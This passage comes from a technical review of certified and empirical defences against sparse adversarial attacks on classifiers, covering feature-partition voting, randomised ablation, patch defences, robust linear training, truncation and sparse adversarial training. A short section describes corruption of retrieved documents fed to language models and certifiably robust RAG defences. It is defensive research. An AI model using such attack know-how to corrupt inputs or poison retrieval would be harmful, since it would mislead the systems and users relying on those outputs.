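When the margin is even, the certificate also depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the labels and let the lower number win. Suppose 24 voters split 15 to 9. Three changed votes would produce a tie at 12 each, so the certificate is 3 if the leading label wins ties and 2 if it loses them. In general,

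certificate = ⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If each corrupted feature gives the attacker full control of one vote, no larger certificate is possible.

In use, the defender has to compute the certificate from the input it receives, which the attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because changing the same features back would restore the original. If the attacker changed at most k features and the received input has a certificate of at least k, the original would have had the same label. But the attack may have lowered the certificate, for example from 8 to 5 after three corruptions. To be sure of still seeing a certificate of k after an attack on k features, the defender needs a certificate of 2k on the original.

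### A run-off between the top two labels

With three or more labels, a plain vote makes little use of the voters who chose neither of the leading two. Hammoudeh and Lowd add a run-off, which they take from earlier work on poisoned training data. Each voter scores every label. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes, and in the second each voter votes for whichever of those two it scored higher. The voters need no retraining.

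Suppose 19 voters choose among five labels, and the earlier letter wins ties. A gets 7 votes, B gets 6, and C, D and E get 2 each. The plain vote certifies nothing, because one voter switching from A to B would make B the winner. But if all six voters who chose C, D or E score A above B, A wins the run-off by 13 to 6.

It takes four corrupted voters for B to beat A in the run-off, since three would leave A ahead by 10 to 9. Replacing B in the run-off with another label takes at least three. Eliminating A in the first round also takes three, because moving three votes from A to C leaves B with 6, C with 5 and A with 4. Two corrupted voters can't do any of these, so the certificate is 2.

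The general rule makes the same checks for every rival label and every pair of rivals. With only two labels, the run-off is identical to the plain vote. In tests with ten labels, the run-off raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The median certificate is the largest number of corrupted pixels for which at least half of the test images are classified correctly and certified.

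### Hiding most of the features at random

Randomised ablation needs only one trained model. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, train it on images in which all but m randomly chosen pixels are hidden. To classify a new image, they make many copies, each showing a different random set of m pixels, and take the model's most common answer.

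The certificate follows from the chance that a copy shows a corrupted feature. If the attacker corrupts k of the d features, that chance is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, m) / C(d, m).

Δ is also the share of corrupted voters when every possible group of m features has its own voter. The attack doesn't change a copy that shows no corrupted feature, so the model gives the same answer for that copy. Let p be the share of all possible copies that vote for the leading label and q the share for the runner-up. In the worst case, the attack lowers p by Δ and raises q by Δ, so the leading label still wins if p − q > 2Δ. A simpler rule ignores the runner-up and requires p − Δ > 1/2.

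The table applies the simpler rule to MNIST. The last two columns give Levine and Feizi's results.

| Pixels shown (m) | Copies that show at least one of 8 corrupted pixels | Share of votes needed to certify 8 pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.8% | 68.8% | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 37.8% | 87.8% | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 66.6% | Impossible | 98.8% | 4 |

With 20 pixels, the model often can't recognise the digit. With 100 pixels, too many copies include a corrupted pixel, so even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against only five corrupted pixels.

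With 45 of 784 pixels shown, the number of possible copies has more than 70 digits, so they can't all be tried. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They then calculate a lower limit for the true share that holds with 95% confidence. If the classifier gives 9,000 of the 10,000 copies that label, the limit is about 89.5%. That is enough to certify the prediction against changes to eight pixels but not nine, which would take 91.4%. If the vote is too close, the classifier abstains.

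The input must also mark which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi store each pixel as a brightness and its inverse, so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and hidden is (0, 0). A method published at about the same time replaced hidden pixels with random values. Its median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, half of Levine and Feizi's, because the input did not show which pixels were real and which were random.

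Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the vote shares alone cannot support a larger certificate for the leading label. Certifying more requires more information about how the model behaves. Their formula also rounds the shares to possible values, but images have so many possible copies that the rounding makes almost no difference.

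Using the runner-up's share of the vote can greatly increase the number of corrupted pixels certified. Suppose the model sees 15 of 1,024 pixels in each copy, and 60% of copies vote for the leader and 10% for the runner-up. Ignoring sampling error, the simpler rule certifies 7 corrupted pixels and the rule with both shares certifies 19. Levine and Feizi state both rules but use the simpler one in their experiments. That choice probably explains much of the later rise in the CIFAR-10 median, from 7 pixels with their version to 10 with Jia and colleagues' version.

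Certificates often cover far fewer features than known attacks must corrupt to change a prediction. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier, the median attack needed to change 31 pixels, compared with a median certificate of 8. The attack had no access to the model's internals, so a stronger one might need fewer.

### How the two methods compare

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both methods on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The tabular datasets are Weather, used to predict temperatures, and Ames, used to predict house prices. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price. The figures for ablation are for Jia and colleagues' version.

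| Data | Features | Median certificate, partition | Clean accuracy | Median certificate, ablation | Clean accuracy | Partition's accuracy when set to match ablation's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% | 84.6% |

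At the same median certificate, partitioning was more accurate on all four datasets. Moving to its larger certificates lowered its accuracy by about 9 to 19 percentage points, the most on Ames and the least on MNIST. Both methods are far less accurate on colour photographs than an unprotected network. The one Levine and Feizi started from classified 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The difference probably arises because a voter that always gets the same evenly spaced pixels is more accurate than one model that has to handle any selection. The number of votes an attacker can reach doesn't explain it. On CIFAR-10, the best partition had 115 voters with about nine pixels each. Thirteen corrupted pixels reach at most 11.3% of those voters, and they would reach 10.9% of random nine-pixel copies. The run-off also matters, since without it partitioning's median on MNIST was 9 pixels, one less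 than ablation's.

On the tabular datasets, partitioning used boosted decision trees as voters, which usually suit such data well. Ablation had to use linear models because trees generally can't be trained with hidden features. Partitioning still had larger certificates and better accuracy when its voters were also linear.

For numerical predictions, the median replaces the vote. A defender who doesn't know the true value can still give a range for the median on the original input. With 21 voters and up to four corrupted features, that median must lie between the 7th and 15th lowest of the voters' answers.

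Partitioning took 7 milliseconds to certify a CIFAR-10 prediction, while ablation took 5.4 seconds because it classified 100,000 copies of the image. Using 10,000 copies, as Levine and Feizi did, would cut that to about half a second. On images, partitioning took about ten times as long as ablation to train on one computer, though separate machines can train the voters at the same time. On the two tabular datasets, partitioning trained 18 and 60 times faster than ablation.

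A partition certificate holds with certainty, whereas an ablation certificate holds only with high probability. A partition certificate also covers corrupted training features. An attacker who controls one sensor during both training and use controls only one vote, because only one voter uses that sensor. With 180 voters, 41% of CIFAR-10 images were certified against changes to 25 pixels, even if the attacker had also altered those pixels in all 50,000 training images.

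This protection assumes the training labels are correct and no preprocessing step mixes features from different groups. Ablation lacks this protection because its single model trains on every feature, so one corrupted column could affect its predictions on all the copies.

### Other certificates for scattered features

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives certificates without a vote. Its classifier, Box-NN, learns a set of boxes, each with a label and an allowed range for every feature. The distance from an input to a box is the number of features outside their ranges, and the input gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one feature alters each distance by at most 1, so the label cannot change if the number of changed features is less than half the difference between the distance to the nearest box and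 the distance to the nearest box with a different label. If those distances are 6 and 33, the certificate covers up to 13 changed features.

Box-NN resembles the perfect defence described earlier, which searches all legitimate inputs for one within k changes, but it uses boxes because listing every legitimate input is impossible. Its median certificate on MNIST was 13 pixels, one more than partitioning with a run-off. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. At small budgets, some settings of the voting methods certified more images than Box-NN. Pal and colleagues found Box-NN hard to train on more complex data, so it is not yet an alternative for colour photographs.

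More recent certificates mostly seem to extend the guarantee to other attackers instead of raising these medians. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers an attacker who replaces a few categorical fields and slightly shifts the numerical ones. On a table of census incomes, with the numerical columns rescaled to a common spread, it certified over 30% of predictions against an L2 shift of 1.9 when no category could change. When two categories could change, it certified nothing beyond a shift of 0.75. It gives no guarantee if the attacker can write any number into a numerical column.

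For votes over random groups of features, *EnsembleSHAP* adds a guarantee that applies when an attack succeeds. It lists the features that most influenced the answer and proves that the list includes at least a certain number of the corrupted ones. Corrupted features can change the result only by changing many votes, which makes them look important. A clean feature's importance can change only through groups it shares with a corrupted one.

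Counting votes may also understate how robust a classifier is, because it assumes that one corrupted feature gives the attacker complete control of a voter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies a related defence against false training labels, which splits up the training rows instead of the features. Analysing how false labels would affect each voter certified more predictions than counting votes, and a single model trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. Similar results may hold for corrupted features. Exact checks of a single network against sparse attacks already exist, and *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) makes them faster.

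### When the corrupted pixels form a patch

A defence can certify predictions against many more corrupted pixels if it assumes the pixels are next to one another, as they are when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best median certificate in Levine and Feizi's tests was 16 of an image's 50,176 pixels. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser, a defence against patches, certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against any square patch covering 2% of the picture, or about 1,000 pixels, and classifies 83.9% of unaltered images correctly.

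PatchCleanser masks one part of the image at a time, using enough masks that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If the model gives the same answer under every mask, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds each second mask in turn. If one of these minority answers stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If none does, it returns the majority answer. If the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the result.

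The same check would work for a table whose features come from a few sources, if the model can handle missing sources. The lender with four sources could hide each source and then each pair, which takes only ten runs. If the answer is right every time, corrupting any one source cannot change it. The model uses at least two sources in each run, whereas each voter in the earlier vote used only one.

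Images need many more model runs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses 666 per image, one for each of 36 masks and each of their 630 pairs. It reports that, with ordinary models, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, because the models misread partly hidden signs. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

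In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position a set number of times. They report up to 13.4% more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with far fewer model runs. When the predictions on the masked copies disagree, their rule picks a label that appears exactly as often as the masks cover each position. But an attacker who could separately control each copy in which the patch stays visible could give exactly that many of them the same wrong label. A defender should check what the proof assumes about those copies before relying on the certificate. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that may already contain a patch when they arrive.

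Patch certificates are reliable only if their assumptions about shape hold. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared general and patch-specific defences on CIFAR-10, using a 5 × 5 square and all eight rectangles with 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Defence | Worst 24-pixel rectangle | Best 24-pixel rectangle | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition with run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
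| Randomised ablation | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| (De)randomised smoothing, for patches | 0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert, for patches | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The score of zero can arise when a defence shows the model one vertical band of the image at a time, because a wide patch touches most of the bands. Suppose there are 32 bands, each four pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch one pixel wide touches only four bands, so most votes are safe. A patch 24 pixels wide touches 27 bands, even if it is only one pixel high, which is enough to overturn any majority.

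Partitioning certifies the same 41.6% for any 24 pixels, whether they form a rectangle, several patches or no pattern. Patch defences lose some or all of their guarantee if there is more than one patch. They make sense against an attacker who can place one sticker of limited size, but not against one who can change scattered pixels or hijack sensors in different places.

### Words and retrieved documents

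A text classifier can treat each word as a feature, but an attacker who inserts or deletes a word also shifts all the words after it. Many certificates for text therefore count edits instead of changed positions. One approach, similar to randomised ablation, deletes words at random and takes a vote over the shortened texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies how many words it deletes and raised the average certificate by more than 50% over two earlier methods. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) needs only one run of the classifier and gives certificates that hold with certainty, but it restricts the design of the network.

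Language models that answer questions from retrieved documents can use a similar vote, treating each document as a feature. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide the documents into groups and have the model answer from each group alone. Since the answers may be worded differently, one version of their method, RobustRAG, counts the keywords in them and has the model write a final answer based only on the most frequent ones. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system, and 38% came with a certificate. The main tests assumed one malicious document among ten, and no method can work unless useful documents outnumber malicious ones.

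Later methods change how the system selects or combines documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples overlapping sets of three documents from the eight it retrieves and combines the model's internal representations of them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tries to keep malicious documents from being retrieved. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another and favors those the search engine ranks as more reliable. This preference helps only if the ranking is trustworthy. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them.

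## Training and scoring that limit the weight of any one feature

Voting spreads the features over many models, but a defender can also train a single model so that no small group of features determines its prediction, or change how the model adds up evidence so that it discards extreme values. A single model usually takes less compute to run than an ensemble and is often more accurate on clean data, because it can use all the features together. For linear classifiers, the defender can often compute the worst case exactly, but the robustness of the neural network versions has only been measured in experiments.

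### Training against the worst deletions

Globerson and Roweis start from the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training a linear classifier. Each feature has a weight, and the products of weights and values add up to a score. For an example with label y, which is +1 or −1, the training loss is zero if y times the score is at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The robust version calculates this loss after an attacker has set the k most harmful features of that example to zero. Training minimises

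½‖w‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ),

where λ sets how much the errors matter compared with keeping the weights small, and sᵢ is the most that deleting k features can take off yᵢ times the score.

Sorting the features by their products yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ is enough to find sᵢ, without searching every set of k features. Deleting feature j removes its product and leaves the others unchanged, so the attacker deletes the k features with the largest products. If the products are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and k = 2, the attacker deletes the first two features and sᵢ = 5 + 3 = 8.

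The order of the products changes as training changes the weights. Globerson and Roweis therefore write sᵢ as the smallest possible value of kz + Σⱼvⱼ, where no vⱼ is negative and z + vⱼ is at least as large as product j. In the example, z = 3 and v = (2, 0, 0, 0) give 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. Training then becomes a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The programme has roughly one variable for every feature of every example, so in 2006 it was practical for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features.

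In tests on 12 pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit, this classifier lost accuracy more slowly than an ordinary SVM as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were removed. On a public spam collection with 57 features, it beat the SVM even with no features missing, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted the 50 training emails. On a second collection with 185 features, it beat the SVM with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always predicting the most common label.

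The digit test deleted pixels at random, so it didn't measure robustness to the attacker assumed in training. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels randomly deleted, training against an attacker who could delete about 25 pixels worked best. This makes sense because 25 well-chosen deletions do more harm than 25 random ones.

Deletion also covers only one false value, zero. If values lie between 0 and 1, adding one constraint per feature extends the programme to an attacker who can write any value in that range. The constraint requires z + vⱼ to be at least yᵢwⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1), the loss from writing 1. If values are unbounded, no training method can protect a linear classifier, because an attacker can flip its output by changing one feature.

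### Training on the average deletion

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, train on the average loss over random deletions instead of the worst. They don't need to generate any damaged copies, because for some losses a formula gives the average. Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, and the surviving values are divided by 1 − q so that the average score stays the same. The average squared loss is then

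(w·x − y)² + (q / (1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term discourages reliance on one feature when others carry the same information. If two features both equal 1, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the sum, but a weight of ½ on each gives the same score and adds only ½ in total.

This training improved performance by 40% to 60%, depending on the loss, when half the pixels of handwritten digits were deleted at random. The version with logistic loss beat Globerson and Roweis's method at every deletion rate. Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst.

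That conclusion applies to random faults, because the test deleted pixels at random and the researchers tuned each method on images with the same deletion rate. If five of 784 pixels are deleted at random, a given important pixel is among them less than 1% of the time, but an attacker can delete it every time. Average-case training takes less computation than worst-case training or a large ensemble. It is a good choice when sensors fail by chance, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

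### Capping the weights

Dekel and colleagues also limit each weight directly, to between −u and u. Suppose every feature lies between −1 and 1 and u = 0.1. No feature can then contribute more than 0.1, so a score of 1.5 needs at least 15 features. Deleting a feature lowers the score by at most 0.1, and replacing its value by at most 0.2. The answer therefore stays the same after any 14 deletions or any seven replacements within the range. An ordinary SVM, which penalises the sum of squared weights, may still put a very large weight on the most useful feature.

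Their first algorithm is a linear programme. When all features count equally, it asks that, after any deletion of up to k features,

y × (score from the surviving features) ≥ (number of surviving features) / (d − k) − ξ,

where ξ is that example's shortfall and training minimises the average shortfall. With d = 100 and k = 5, the score has to reach 1 when 95 features survive and about 1.05 when all 100 do. This amounts to more than 75 million constraints per example, but a rewriting similar to Globerson and Roweis's reduces them to a few hundred without changing the solution.

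In one experiment, Dekel and colleagues gave each example 20 ordinary features and two exact copies of the correct label. They had flipped 20% of the labels, so the ordinary features alone could not give an error much below 20%. When they removed both copies at test time, the SVM's error rose from zero to 47.7%, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. The linear programme's error was 22%.

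To get that result, the researchers had assigned each copy ten times the importance of an ordinary feature. The attacker can delete only a limited total of importance. A feature's importance value can measure how informative it is or, as Dekel and colleagues suggest in their 2008 version, what it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test. In most of their experiments, the researchers based the values on how well the best threshold on each feature predicts the label.

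Under this choice, corrupting an important feature uses more of the attacker's budget, which can be unrealistic. When all pixels had equal value on the larger set of handwritten digits, the attacker could ruin every classifier tested, even with a small budget. The good results there depend on the assumption that important pixels are better protected, for instance by more reliable sensors. That assumption fails if an attacker can overwrite any pixel with the same effort. A defender should base the values on the effort needed to corrupt each feature, as in the earlier example of the lender's four sources.

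With the values they chose, Dekel and colleagues did about as well as Globerson and Roweis on tumour and spam data and clearly better on two sets of digits, which have more redundancy. They studied corruption only with random false values, which matters because an attacker who picks the values can do much more damage. With 100 corrupted features and u = 0.1, random values between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero have at most a 1% chance of contributing less than about −3 to the score in total. An attacker can make them contribute −10.

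The linear programme needed a server with 16 GB of memory for the larger digit set. The second algorithm, a variant of the Perceptron, avoids this by reading one example at a time:

1. Hide the features whose loss does the most harm under the current weights.
2. If the remaining score falls short of what the linear programme would require, move the weights of the visible features towards the correct answer.
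3. Reset any weight that has passed u or −u to that limit.
4. After the last example, use the average of all the weights along the way.

It was slightly less accurate than the linear programme when features were deleted and more accurate when they were corrupted. Dekel and colleagues prove that its expected loss approaches the lowest that any classifier with capped weights can reach. But for 784 features, 60,000 examples and u = 1, the bound on the gap is about 0.65 at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful. A defender would learn more by calculating the exact robust accuracy on held-out data, using the sorted products described earlier.

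A weight cap limits a false value's effect to the weight times the feature's range, which can be many times what a true value contributes. In the earlier example with four strong and 96 weak features, a weak feature normally adds 0.05 to the score but can subtract 0.5 when corrupted, so ten changes defeat the equally weighted sum. Voting avoids this problem. If each of the 100 features casts one vote for the label it favours, the majority stays correct after 49 changes. The difference largely disappears for yes-or-no features, because their values are already at one end of their range.

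### A malware detector with bounded weights

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin is a linear SVM whose yes-or-no features each record whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a network address. An attacker who changes K features lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. If the absolute weights of d features add up to 1, a single change can lower the score by 1 when one feature has all the weight, but only by 1/d when the weights are equal.

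Their version, Sec-SVM, gives every weight its own lower and upper limit. This suits malware because attackers mostly add features. Adding a feature helps the attacker only if its weight is negative, meaning the feature is typical of harmless apps. The defender can therefore limit negative weights tightly and leave others looser. To choose the limits, Demontis and colleagues simulate an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and maximise a weighted sum of clean accuracy and average accuracy under attack over a range of attack budgets.

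*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) reports that an attacker could fool the original detector by adding a negligible number of features. In simulated attacks, Sec-SVM outperformed both the ordinary SVM and earlier classifiers designed for security. It detected only slightly less malware when there was no attack.

There is a proof of the limit on how far each change can move the score, but only experimental evidence that detection improves. Evenly spread weights help less against an attacker who transplants a whole block of code from a harmless app, since that changes many features at once. Sec-SVM is preferable to voting when the detector has to run on a phone, or when attackers can change features in only one direction, since a plain vote can't account for that restriction.

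### Dropping the most extreme terms

The methods so far change the training but still add up every term. The truncated classifier from Delgosha and colleagues instead drops the k largest and k smallest products and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 1. The plain sum is 1.5 and the truncated sum is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. If an attacker changes the first product to −100, the plain sum falls to −99. The truncated sum leaves out −100 and 0.4, so it is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

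No other change to one feature can push the truncated sum lower. When an attacker can change k features, the worst attack on a positive answer overwrites the k largest products with huge negative numbers. Truncation then discards those false values and the k largest of the remaining products. A positive answer is therefore safe exactly when the d − 2k smallest original products have a positive sum, and a negative answer is safe when the d − 2k largest have a negative sum. A defender can use these conditions to compute the robust accuracy of a truncated linear classifier on test data, for arbitrary false values and without running an attack.

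Delgosha and colleagues use a looser bound in their proofs, under which the truncated sum after an attack differs from the original plain sum by at most 8k times the largest product. In the example, this allows a difference of 4, while the real difference is at most 0.9. The looseness helps explain why their guarantee is useless for 10,000 weak features even at k = 1, as the earlier calculation showed. The exact rule gives much better figures for the same data. The table compares them with a vote in which each feature counts as +1 if its value is positive and a coin toss breaks ties.

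| Corrupted features (k) | Worst-case error, truncated sum | Worst-case error, one vote per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 21% |
| 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 36% | 27% |

Truncation is the better choice when the budget is small and clean accuracy matters more, because it keeps the size of each value, while the vote keeps only its sign. But truncation loses two of the most helpful products for each unit of budget, and by k = 17 it is no better than guessing. The vote reaches that point only at about k = 40, where no classifier can do better.

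### Why the best features may have to go

Under attack, an informative feature can do more harm than good. Suppose the classifier also has 20 strong features, each with a mean of 0.1 or −0.1, alongside these 10,000 weak ones with means of 0.01 or −0.01. The best clean classifier weights the strong features ten times as heavily, and the clean error falls from 15.9% to 13.7%. But each strong feature is mostly noise, and nearly half of them favour the wrong label in any one input. An attacker with a budget of ten overwrites strong features that favour the right label. Truncation removes the false values but can't recover the true ones, so the remaining strong features mostly favour the wrong label and the error rises to slightly more than 50%. If the classifier ignores all 20 strong features, its worst-case error is 36%.

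Delgosha and colleagues call this step filtration. In their earlier example with one stronger feature among a million, their bound allows a budget of roughly 100 if the classifier keeps the strong feature and 1,000 if it discards it, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much of that gap arises because the bound is loose, since one feature can add only one large product. Filtration has a real effect when there are many strong features.

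Their rule for choosing which features to discard is asymptotic and can fail badly at practical sizes. For the 10,000 weak features and k = 10, it would discard more than 9,000. It is safer to rank the features by strength, try several cut-offs and compare the exact worst-case errors on validation data.

A defender can also let training choose. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, point out that optimising the weights of a truncated classifier under attack can replace filtration, because a weight can go to zero. They prove that the classifier with the fewest errors under attack on the training data approaches the best truncated linear classifier as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data. The bound's main term is

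√( (d/n) · log( en [C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)] / d ) ),

multiplied by an unspecified constant, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 features and a budget of five, this term falls to 0.1 only at about 400,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that training finds the worst attack on every example and the best possible weights. Sorting takes care of the attack, but no known fast method is sure to find the best weights.

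### Truncation inside a neural network

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* replaces every weighted sum in a network's first layer with a truncated one, so that extreme values don't reach later layers. It combines this with adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and adds the successful attacks to the training data. The attack, Sparse-RS, randomly changes a few pixels and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

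The table shows accuracy when both networks had adversarial training. The attacker could write values up to 100 times the normal range and query the network 300 or 5,000 times per image.

| Data and first layer | Clean accuracy | Three pixels, 5,000 queries | Eight pixels, 300 queries | Eight pixels, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST digits, truncated | 98.7% | 93.0% | 85.9% | 58.8% |
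| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary | 87.7% | 39.7% | 52.9% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, truncated | 87.3% | 67.8% | 70.7% | 53.1% |

Truncation barely reduced clean accuracy and greatly improved accuracy under attack. But the truncated network's accuracy on digits with eight corrupted pixels fell by 27 percentage points when the attacker's queries increased from 300 to 5,000, and it might well fall further with more. The paper proves its guarantees only for truncated linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

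On digits, a system that rejects impossible pixel values would get most of the benefit of truncation without using it. In a second test, the researchers measured how many pixels an attack had to change to fool the network on the median image. When the attacker could use values up to 100 times the normal range, the attack had to change one pixel for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one. When the attacker had to stay within the normal range, the numbers were 13 and 21. On photographs, truncation still helped a lot within the normal range, raising the number from 3 to 17.

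The paper also states that randomised ablation fails against values outside the normal range, but the researchers did not test this claim. The ablation certificate described earlier holds whatever the false values are.

Truncation makes sense for a network that must accept unbounded readings and can't be run the thousands of times that ablation requires. Voting is the better choice for a defender who needs a proof for each prediction.

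### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training can also work without truncation when values have a fixed range. sAT and sTRADES, whose CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier, both train this way. For each batch of training images, an attack called Sparse-PGD uses the network's gradients over 20 steps to choose which pixels to change and their new values. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss on the altered images. In sAT, this is the usual loss for the correct label. In sTRADES, the network also learns from clean images, and its prediction on each clean image is the target for the altered version. Training allows 120 changed pixels, while the tests allow only 20.

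Each attack step needs its own pass through the network, which makes training slow. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that each method took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 with one GPU. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT took 325 hours.

Cutting the attack used in training to one step reduces computation but can ruin the defence. With one step, sAT's accuracy under a strong 20-pixel attack fell from 36.2% to 0%, and sTRADES's fell from 61.7% to 31.0%. One network trained with one-step sAT correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. It had learned to recognise that attack and use it as a clue to the label, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

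For attacks that change every pixel slightly, this failure usually comes from changes of the wrong size, so existing remedies adjust the size. Zhong and colleagues found that with sparse attacks, the problem is which pixels are changed. Shrinking the one-step changes did not reveal the network's weakness, and the strong attack changed very different pixels from the one-step attack. The usual remedies were therefore ineffective or insufficient.

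Sparse attacks also make training unstable. If two separate sets of 20 pixels are almost equally harmful, a tiny change in the network's weights can make the attack switch from one set to the other, which abruptly changes the direction of the weight updates. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on these jumps that grows with the distance between the two attacks. When every pixel can move by only 8/255, that distance is limited because two attacks can't differ by more than 16/255 in any pixel. Even 20-step sAT collapsed in their tests unless each attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the network.

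Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace a target such as "100% cat" with probabilities spread over several labels, based partly on the network's earlier predictions. A mixed loss includes both clean and attacked images, so a sudden change in the attack affects only part of the loss. They also add random noise to the training images. With one-step training, the mixed loss alone reached only 2.6% accuracy under attack, and one form of soft labels alone reached 29.3%. The full combination, Fast-LS-ℓ0, reached 63.0% in 50 minutes. The 20-step version of sTRADES with the same additions reached 65.5% in five hours and 22 minutes. The fast method took 44 hours on the part of ImageNet.

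The theorems here are about the smoothness of the loss, not the network's predictions, so all the accuracies are upper estimates. Newer attacks have already lowered the accuracies of the original sAT and sTRADES.

On photographs, the choice between adversarial training and voting depends on whether the defender needs a certificate. The original sTRADES classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than the voting ensembles described earlier, but those ensembles come with certificates that no future attack can weaken. Adversarial training is the better choice when most inputs are clean and the defender can keep testing the network against new attacks.

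## Detecting, repairing or rejecting corrupted inputs

Training and voting prepare a classifier before it goes into use. A defender can also examine each input as it arrives and then repair it, refuse to classify it or raise an alarm.

Refusing corrupted inputs takes less redundancy than repairing them. In the earlier example of five sensors that each report the label as 0 or 1, a majority vote repairs up to two corruptions. A defender who refuses every input except 00000 and 11111 gives a wrong answer only if the attacker corrupts all five. If the attacker can corrupt up to k features, refusal works when legitimate inputs with different labels differ in at least k + 1 features, because the attacker then can't turn one into another. Perfect repair requires them to differ in at least 2k + 1.

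But corrupting a single sensor now forces a refusal. A compromise is to answer when at most one sensor disagrees with the rest and refuse when the sensors split 3 to 2. This rule never gives a wrong answer with up to three corrupted sensors, and the attacker has to corrupt two to force a refusal.

### Repairing inputs that have a simple structure

A perfect defence would search a list of legitimate inputs, but some data have a simple structure that a defender can use instead. Suppose ten sensors measure the same temperature, 5 degrees, and an attacker changes one reading to 105. The average is now 15, and the reading furthest from it is the false one. If the defender replaces that reading with the average, the new average is 6. Repeating this step gives averages of 5.1 and then 5.01. The same method would correct a larger false value, but it would take more rounds.

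Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, apply this idea, known as sparse recovery, to images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. In most natural images a few large coefficients carry nearly all the information, which is why JPEG compression works. The received image is y = x + e, where x is a clean image with about s important coefficients and e is zero except at the k or fewer corrupted pixels. The method starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two steps:

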